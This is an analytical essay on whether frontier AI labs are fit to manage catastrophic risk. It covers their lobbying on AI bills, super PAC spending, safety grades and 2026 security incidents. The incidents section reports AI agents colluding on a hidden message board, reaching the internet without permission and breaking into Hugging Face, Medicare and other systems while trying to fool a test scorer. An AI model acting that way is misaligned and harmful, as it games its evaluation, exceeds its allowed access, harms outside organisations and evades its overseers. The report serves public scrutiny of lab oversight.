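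The concern is that a lab with much more capable AI might keep its best model for itself and use it to find weaknesses in other people's computers, influence public opinion or run businesses across the economy. Even without military force, the lab could become too difficult for a government to overrule if the government depended so heavily on its models for defence and administration that shutting the company down would do more immediate damage than leaving it alone.

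Automation would also weaken one of the few checks that have worked against the people in charge of a lab, which is researchers' ability to refuse and leave. Founders who wanted to do something dangerous today could face the same problem from their staff that OpenAI's board did in 2023. If AI systems did most of the research, founders would need fewer people to cooperate, and giving employees a vote would be a weaker check if there were fewer of them.

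This outcome is speculative. Rival labs and foreign governments would probably have capable models too, and a government that noticed the danger early could still act. But the danger may be hard to notice, because the lab could be using its most important systems internally before any customer saw them. A government that waited for proof that a company had become too powerful might by then need the company's help to regulate it. Government control could also concentrate power. If an American president took direct control of the strongest lab, he would hold more power than either he or the lab had alone, and the people who can now refuse him as outsiders would work for him.

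## What labs' lobbying shows about their fitness

Labs can escape regulation without outgrowing the state, by persuading lawmakers not to pass it. Critics treat this lobbying as evidence about whether the labs deserve the trust they ask for in handling catastrophic risk. They argue that a company that meant to keep its safety promises should have little to fear from a law enforcing them, so a company that fights such a law wants to remain free to break its promises.

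### How much a lab's opposition proves

How strongly a lab's lobbying suggests that it is unfit depends on how often a fit lab would lobby the same way. Call a lab fit if it would accept a large loss to avoid a catastrophe, and suppose an observer starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that a particular lab is unfit. The lab then opposes a bill that would impose expensive new duties. If 90% of unfit labs and 60% of fit ones would oppose the bill, the observer should multiply the odds by 90/60. The odds rise only to 1.5 to 1, which is a 60% chance that the lab is unfit.

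Now suppose the bill only requires each lab to do what its own safety framework already promises. Fit labs have much less reason to object, so perhaps 10% of them would oppose it, compared with 60% of unfit ones. A lab's opposition now multiplies the odds that it is unfit by six, and the observer should put the chance at about 86%.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has a sample of labs known to be fit or unfit from which to measure real ones. But they illustrate why counting the bills a lab has opposed is a poor way to judge its fitness. Opposition to two costly bills would raise the odds to 2.25 to 1 only if the lab decided on each bill separately. If a lab opposes every state bill because it wants a federal law, it has made one decision, so its opposition to the second bill adds almost no evidence.

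Critics must also accept this calculation when it favors a lab. If a lab did not oppose the bill that enforced its own promises, the odds that it was unfit would fall to about 0.44 to 1. A critic who treats opposition as recklessness and support as a plot against smaller rivals would reach the same verdict whatever the lab did, so the lab's lobbying would not be evidence about its fitness.

### The EU AI Act and SB 1047

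The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. In 2022, while lawmakers were deciding how to treat general-purpose models, OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, according to documents TIME published in 2023. The final law largely took that approach and gave general-purpose models separate duties. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents.

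OpenAI's argument was reasonable, since the same model can write a poem or reject a job applicant, and plenty of companies fit to manage these risks would have argued the same. In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice explaining how developers could comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta still had to comply with the Act but refused to sign the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

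California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, went further than the EU did. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who violated the law.

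OpenAI opposed SB 1047, saying that the federal government should regulate frontier safety and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta opposed it too, while Musk supported it. Anthropic instead asked for amendments, including the removal of a proposed state agency and limits on the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. After legislators made many of these changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the most expensive models, even if a smaller one was doing something dangerous.

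Anthropic's objection to lawsuits before harm occurs concerned the part of SB 1047 that mattered most for catastrophes, because a penalty imposed after a $20 trillion disaster cannot make a $1 trillion company careful. But the field was young, and a new agency might have forced labs to take the wrong precautions. The bill also relied on words such as "unreasonable", which had not yet been tested in court for this technology. A fit company could have opposed SB 1047 for those reasons, so opposing it, like opposing the costly bill in the example, is very weak evidence that a lab is unfit.

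### The transparency laws

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped most of what the labs had disliked. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, the bill requires AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. These companies must generally tell the state within 15 days if unauthorized access or loss of control leads to harm, and within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

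OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, although it already published its own safety framework. This is the closest real case to a lab fighting a law that enforces its own promises. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI argued that inconsistent state rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones ignored them, and that consistent federal guidelines would serve everyone better. Some fit companies would agree. If that argument led 30% of fit labs to oppose the bill, rather than 10%, the observer's odds that the lab is unfit would rise to 2 to 1 instead of 6 to 1.

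OpenAI's proposed alternative is more damaging than its objection. In March 2025, it had proposed protecting companies from state rules on frontier model security if they voluntarily let a federal agency review their models, according to Insurance Journal (2025). If OpenAI had objected only to inconsistency between state rules, it could have asked for a single binding federal rule, but it asked to replace binding state rules with a voluntary federal arrangement.

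New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores, in June 2025. That version would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark of Anthropic complained at the time that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies, which Bores denied. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53, removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the amended law, as well as Illinois's SB 315, another transparency law.

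By 2026, the two labs had accepted disclosure requirements. Neither California nor New York had given anyone the power to stop a release, although both bills had included that power before the veto and the negotiations. A lab that already does most of what such laws require gives up little by supporting them.

OpenAI's account of its own record is also too generous. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported" (Lehane, 2026). The claim is true if it refers to the period after the law passed, but it omits that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill.

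In the same September post, Lehane endorsed two California bills about checking the labs' work. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. Both had already passed the legislature and were headed to Newsom. OpenAI's endorsement could still influence his decision, but the company had not helped the bills through their most uncertain stage. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of the bills, and said it had changed its mind because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

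### Attempts to override the states

Federal law can pre-empt, or override, state law. The effect on AI depends on what Congress puts in place of the state rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no comparable federal rules to replace them. Amodei publicly opposed the ban as "too blunt", and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

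Industry supporters of pre-emption say they want a national standard. A nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, the largest industry-backed political group, has run advertisements asking Congress for one, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Leading the Future itself opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Public First Action, the advocacy group that Anthropic funds, opposes pre-emption unless it comes with a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Both sides could therefore endorse a national standard and still disagree about almost everything in it.

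OpenAI has partly moved away from its 2025 proposal. In June 2026 it published a federal blueprint that would build on the California, New York and Illinois laws, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security + Technology. Lehane wrote in September that states should keep legislating until Congress acts, and that harmonising their rules should not prevent further changes. A federal law could follow that advice by setting minimum requirements and letting states go further. If it set maximum requirements, it would stop a state from adding the power to block a release.

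### The campaign money

Super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, brought this dispute into the 2026 midterms. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which uses Federal Election Commission data. Four people gave $75 million of that. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in OpenAI, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each.

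Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its official filing for January to March, shows how concentrated its support was. The group's only income that quarter was $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz and about $225,000 in interest. It gave $10 million to other political committees and ended March with $51.1 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports the group's claim to have raised more than $140 million, but that total includes affiliated groups, so it is not comparable with the filing.

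OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, which makes the donation weaker evidence about the company than its own letter to Newsom. But fitness also depends on the people who would make a lab's decisions, and Brockman is one of them. He also signed the voluntary White House accord for OpenAI in September, and has written that being "pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation".

Leading the Future's best-known target was Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in New York and lost in June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Leading the Future and its rival, Public First, spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. So OpenAI's president helped pay for a campaign against the sponsor of a law that OpenAI says it supports.

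The race is weaker evidence that industry money can buy an election. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores lost even though the side that wanted more regulation spent almost twice as much.

After the race, OpenAI employees protested, and the Brockmans abandoned a plan to give another $25 million. In an internal message quoted in Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*, Brockman wrote that the super PAC had "become so much of a distraction for people here". He did not say he had changed his mind about its policies. The episode is better evidence that staff can still restrain a lab's leaders than that the leaders now want strict rules.

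*Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* (Freeman, 2026) cites tax and state filings showing that Meta put $45 million of company money into a committee that can work in several states and $20 million into one for California. Meta launched both after warning that California's technology bills were too burdensome. By October the committees had refunded $25 million, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), so Meta's net contribution was about $40 million. Because this was the company's own decision, it counts more directly against Meta than the Brockmans' donation does against OpenAI. However, the money was meant to influence technology policy in general, much of which has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

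Anthropic has also given $40 million to Public First Action in two donations. Anthropic (2026) says both were for public education and policy work and that the group cannot use them to influence any election. The restriction has a limited effect, because the group can now spend more of its other donations on campaigns. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Amodei separately gave $1 million to the Public First network, Sledge reports. Anthropic's employees can also donate to candidates through a company PAC, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) notes that federal law caps each person's contribution at $5,000 a year.

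In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the results. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 of them won. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million. The success rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

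Industry support did not always help candidates where voters had a real choice. Leading the Future's network spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in heavily Republican South Carolina. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architect of Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with help from Public First. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, describes the Democrats' victory as a warning to politicians who side with the industry.

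However, opponents of regulation can get what they want without winning many elections. A bill must pass both houses and avoid a veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the vote that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A donor who wants no law needs only enough friendly senators to block one. But donors cannot be sure that the politicians they support will stay on their side. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

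### Whether the reversals cost enough to count

The labs now ask for more regulation than they accepted in 2024. Anthropic's June 2026 Advanced AI Framework would let governments verify companies' safety claims, fine those with unsafe practices, and slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. In a blueprint the same month, OpenAI proposed mandatory federal evaluations before release but said regulators should not decide whether a model could be deployed, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). In September, Lehane called for mandatory national rules and for governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

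A lab's change of position is good evidence of fitness only if an unfit lab would have been reluctant to make it. Suppose 80% of fit labs and 60% of unfit ones would endorse a popular bill after an embarrassing accident. An observer who put the odds that a lab was unfit at 2 to 1 after the fight over SB 53 would lower them only to 1.5 to 1 if the lab endorsed the bill. If the proposal were instead so expensive that 40% of fit labs and 10% of unfit ones would support it, the same observer would lower the odds from 2 to 1 to 0.5 to 1 if the lab supported it.

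OpenAI's reversal seems to have required little sacrifice. In August, a month after its agents hacked Hugging Face, the company asked California to make labs monitor their models during training and testing. OpenAI had already begun strengthening those controls, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law would impose similar costs on its competitors, so even a lab that cared only about profit might want one. In September, Lehane said OpenAI expected to support serious federal legislation, but he did not commit the company to a particular bill. The reversal would be more convincing if OpenAI endorsed a bill that let regulators block its next release, a power its June proposal did not give them.

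Still, OpenAI did ask Congress for binding duties on itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* notes that the duties OpenAI listed resemble the system the EU had just agreed to scale back. If Congress grants the request, OpenAI cannot easily withdraw it. Critics who call the request worthless would have to explain why Congress should not grant it.

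Anthropic's proposal would cost more if it became law. In 2024 the company asked California to limit enforcement before harm had occurred, but two years later it asked for the government to have the power to block a release in advance. Because Anthropic relies so heavily on its newest models, a blocked release could be very expensive. But asking for the law costs much less than the law itself would. If Anthropic's campaign raised the chance of such a law by one percentage point, and the law then cost it one quarter's revenue, the expected loss would be about $170 million. The $40 million it gave to Public First Action equals about five hours of revenue at its third-quarter rate. A rule that also delayed its rivals would cost it even less. The proposal is better evidence of fitness than OpenAI's, but Anthropic has not yet had to obey it.

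### Rules that burden rivals

Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that OpenAI's proposed additions to SB 53 could create a "moat" protecting established labs from newer ones, though he added that the protections might be necessary anyway. OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2025 when it was asking for fewer state rules, warning Newsom that young companies often could not absorb the costs that large firms could.

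If compliance costs every company $50 million a year, a company that earns $500 million spends 10% of its revenue on it, while one that earns $50 billion spends 0.1%. Legislators can reduce this disparity by exempting small developers, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold. Anthropic took in $386 million in 2024, so even a well-known frontier lab would have fallen below the threshold on that year's revenue. The objection that regulation gives large labs a moat is therefore weak against SB 53 as it stands. It would become stronger if legislators lowered the threshold without reducing the duties. The exemption also has a drawback, because a company can build a dangerous model before it earns much money.

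Capture is also a problem for critics who want the government to take over from the labs. If the companies can shape a disclosure law, they could probably also shape the budget and staffing of a public AI agency, which would need their engineers and computers. The lobbying record is a strong reason to have someone other than the labs draft the rules, but it gives much less support to the idea that a public custodian would be free of their influence.

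## What the 2026 security incidents show about labs' control of their own systems

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers during training or testing. Neither company had intended this. A lab cannot stop a break-in it does not know about, so the time each lab took to notice matters as much as the damage.

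The table compares four cases. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. Services Australia is the government agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

| Who was harmed | Who noticed first | When the lab knew | When others heard | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | July 20, nine days after the breach began | OpenAI admitted its role on July 21 | OpenAI monitors more of its tests and isolates them better |
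| Services Australia | OpenAI | By August 12, up to 54 days after the breach | OpenAI emailed the agency on September 10; the public heard two weeks later | Australia is preparing rules on reporting |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | Anthropic, in at least two cases | Late July; the first breach was in April | Anthropic told the public on July 30 | Anthropic suspended its cyber tests and tightened controls |
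| A German coding wiki | Unclear | Weeks before the press reported it | Outside researchers and Reuters made it public | OpenAI said it should disclose more |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack by an autonomous AI system and said the company didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20. By then the agents had also broken into OpenAI's research network, which set off the alert that started the investigation.

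OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to stop them. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led responders to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents then overloaded a shared system, which failed on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyber tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

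Responders had identified the message board in June, yet the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. This was largely a failure of management, since OpenAI had the power to stop the run and an alert had already flagged it. A ministry could make the same mistake, but a rule requiring a halt after any escape would have meant that the staff on call did not have to decide.

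OpenAI also did not use a precaution it knew about. It already ran software on many training runs that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not extended this monitoring to the tests in question. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate was made in hindsight and may overstate how well the system OpenAI had in July would have worked. Unless the monitoring was expensive, overconfidence is a better explanation than profit for why OpenAI had not extended it.

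The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, and it had to use an open model instead. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards on the attacking agents to measure their full abilities.

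Afterwards OpenAI shut down the family of models mainly responsible and locked away their weights, the files that contain a trained model. It reported that this was done by July 23, then found and shut down one more version on July 29. It also temporarily paused some training, and now requires monitoring for all tool-using training and tests of its more capable models. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These changes address the failures of June and July, but OpenAI adopted them voluntarily.

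### What the independent reviewers could check

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI for six days without payment from the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and a few agents refused to take part.

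The agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI had given them 898 hacking problems, including 198 that none of its models had solved, and 93% of the problems discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI says the agents' search for solutions online was a main cause of the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

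Neither account describes an AI trying to seize power, which supports the defenders' view that this was far from a catastrophe. The cause is still worrying, because labs routinely train models by rewarding them for high scores. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the main model had reinforced attempts to cheat by probing the company's systems, and that these attempts had become more common during the run.

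The review was much less useful for judging OpenAI as a custodian. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the published text. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response from the review. The reviewers could not run the main model. Because there was so much material, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of it, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

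They nevertheless called the exercise an excellent precedent, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to have considerably more access, including the ability to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. An embedded evaluator with that access could have asked why the test continued after June 27, but would also have needed legal authority to make the lab stop it.

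### Australia waited 83 days

On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct what happened next.

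OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12, during a review of billions of past training and test runs. It waited 29 days before emailing Services Australia, using an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. The agency's staff did not notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September, he said he did not believe the agent had accessed any personal information.

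OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company's response "was not good enough". He said it had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the victims, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Wanting more facts might justify a delay of a few days, but not a month. Services Australia confirmed on September 15 that the weakness was real, so an early warning could have let the agency fix it while OpenAI kept investigating. OpenAI knew how to give such a warning because in July, one day after its responders found the damage, it had told a software supplier about a flaw its agents had exploited.

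The government might also have learned of the breach informally. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Altman about a week before OpenAI sent the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach at the time.

The case also contains some of the best evidence of OpenAI's good faith. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By October the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and it said it was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more. A company that cared only about its reputation would probably have searched less thoroughly.

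### Anthropic's tests and the contractors

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three in which they had broken into real organisations, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) nine days after OpenAI's disclosure and urged other labs to do similar reviews. The earliest intrusion happened in April, and two of the three victims had not noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026).

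Three break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. The risk in any single run is low, but a million runs at that rate would produce about 21 break-ins. Labs operate at a scale where rare accidents happen repeatedly, so they need to check for them regularly. Anthropic found its own only after a competitor's accident prompted it to check.

Anthropic blamed Claude's breaches of three companies on a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner that left internet access switched on, and said its models had not been trying to escape (Valverde, 2026). OpenAI had a similar problem with Irregular, a contractor that tests its models. According to an OpenAI post quoted by Willison (2026), Irregular mistakenly connected a test to the internet and gave the fictional target a name that matched a real website, so the model attacked the real site.

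Defenders of the labs are right to separate these accidents from the Hugging Face attack. A model that attacks the wrong website because someone misconfigured a test has not defeated a working barrier, and checking the connection beforehand would have prevented the harm. But the labs chose their contractors and remain responsible for them. The contractors' mistakes suggest that the labs failed to check their equipment, more than that they face an uncontrollable technology. That failure is easier to fix, but it is still a reason for concern.

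### Incidents that outsiders made public

The labs have been open about some incidents but not others. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, according to researchers cited in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about the edits for weeks without disclosing them while it dealt with the criticism over Hugging Face. OpenAI said it chose not to publicise the case because it was similar to incidents it had already disclosed.

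That policy is a bad one for measuring risk, because outsiders need to know how many similar incidents there have been, though it might be sensible for a company deciding what its readers will find interesting. In Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI accepts that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and points out that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

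Fortune (2026) reported that researchers soon traced more agent activity to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July. The edits did little harm, but the researchers found them from public traces, while OpenAI had the agents' own records.

Critics can fairly say that several of the labs' disclosures came only after someone else had exposed a problem. Hugging Face announced its breach five days before OpenAI did, Anthropic's review followed OpenAI's admission, and OpenAI discussed the German wiki after Reuters had written about it. The Medicare email is an important exception. The technical report on Hugging Face also contains far more embarrassing detail than OpenAI needed to publish, including the decision not to stop the run in June. The labs have been more candid about known incidents than a purely self-protective company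 would be, but the public cannot tell how many other incidents the labs have found.

### What the official inquiries have produced

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August, demanding more information about their security practices. Anthropic told the newspaper that the field needed stronger, shared standards for building and securing test environments. Her letter has less legal force than the California attorney general's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

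Australia moved towards new legislation on November 10, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review into the Medicare breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models go rogue. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the published recommendation, which is weaker and says only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound" reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review creates no duty and sets no start date. The government did not release the review's findings, so outsiders cannot check how the review reached its conclusions.

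HeadTopics reports that the government also plans a regulator that can impose penalties, and that it is considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Companies that report incidents promptly would probably get some protection from penalties. This matters because a lab that expects punishment for every incident it discovers has a reason not to search its records.

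OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences for the Medicare breach itself. Australia's federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome mandatory reporting. Such a rule would have shortened the wait between August 12 and September 10, but not the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach. A regulator would also have to require monitoring to shorten those eight weeks.

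### How reassuring is the limited harm?

Albanese described the Medicare hack as minor. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Nobody has reported deaths or large financial losses from any of these incidents, so they are weak evidence that a lab is about to cause a catastrophe.

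The incidents are stronger evidence about whether a lab could stop an attack by its own agents. The attack on Hugging Face slowed on July 12, about a week before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. Wijk and colleagues attribute the slowdown to many of the agents' runs having ended and to the agents having found nothing useful for fooling the scorer. OpenAI's control therefore did little to limit the harm. The reviewers did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

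Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will solve the problem. Defenders can reply that OpenAI's experiments suggest much of the danger is avoidable. Giving the models the instructions and software used with its public products could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But labs sometimes remove those protections deliberately to find out what a model can do, and a lab that runs enough agents would still see many failures after a hundredfold reduction.

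The incidents are a good argument for requiring labs to monitor their internal tests, halt them after an escape and report breaches quickly. They are a weaker argument for prohibition, because regulators have not yet tried enforcing those duties.

### Comparing labs with governments

Government computer security is often poor too. A 2024 audit found that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents were only "partly effective" (GovTech Review, *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident*, 2024). The Australian National Audit Office also notes that government bodies accounted for 31% of the incidents reported to the country's cyber security agency in 2022–23.

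These figures do not show whether a government would control frontier AI better. An intruder got into Services Australia's system, whereas OpenAI failed to stop its own system from intruding on someone else. State hacking tools that escaped or pathogens that leaked from public laboratories would be closer comparisons. The 31% also counts reports rather than failures, and an organisation that looks carefully for failures and reports them honestly will file more reports.

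Suppose a lab and a ministry each have ten escapes a year. If the lab finds and publishes eight and the ministry only two, the lab will look four times as dangerous. A fair comparison would need the number of escapes relative to the amount of risky work, how long each took to detect, how much harm followed, and an independent estimate of how many incidents never became public. Secrecy makes that estimate especially hard to obtain for military programmes.

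The OpenAI post that described Irregular's mistake also covered an attack during tests of the same kind of model at the UK's AI Security Institute, a public body. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison between private and government testing, and it means that moving this work into government would not by itself prevent such accidents.

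## How labs score on safety, and whether the differences matter

Incident counts are unreliable for comparing labs, but several groups have graded labs on their policies, tests and promises. Anthropic and OpenAI usually score highest and xAI well below them, which makes it harder to argue that every lab is unfit for the same reasons.

### Three sets of grades

The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, mostly from public documents. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, then graded the companies in six areas using 37 indicators.

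Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and Meta (1.32) got a D+. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87), got a D-. xAI (0.65), China's DeepSeek (0.47) and France's Mistral (0.33) failed.

The area most relevant to catastrophe is existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade there, a D+, and six companies failed. Reviewers found that even the three strongest labs had "no explicit safety strategy". The gap between the best and worst letter grades was narrower here than in any other area. A company can therefore lead the index by a wide margin and still be only slightly better prepared for the worst outcomes.

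The overall grade measures catastrophic risk less directly, because an area that includes watermarking and user privacy counts as much as existential safety. Companies can also earn credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A lab could therefore score lower just for disagreeing with the institute about prohibition.

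*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks based only on their text. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk it would accept. The researchers admit that they set a standard which older industries took decades to reach. Anthropic's score applies to its framework before the company dropped its promise to pause.

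A third group checked whether companies had met the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from leading AI companies in 2023, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched the publications of 16 signatories up to the end of 2024 for evidence. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple 13%, and the average was 53%. Apple had signed only in July 2024, so it had much less time than the others. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

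| Lab | Overall safety, Future of Life Institute | Safety framework, Stelling and colleagues | White House commitments, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 34% | At least 60% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 33% | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 20% | At least 60% (Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 21% | At least 60% |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 16% | Did not sign |

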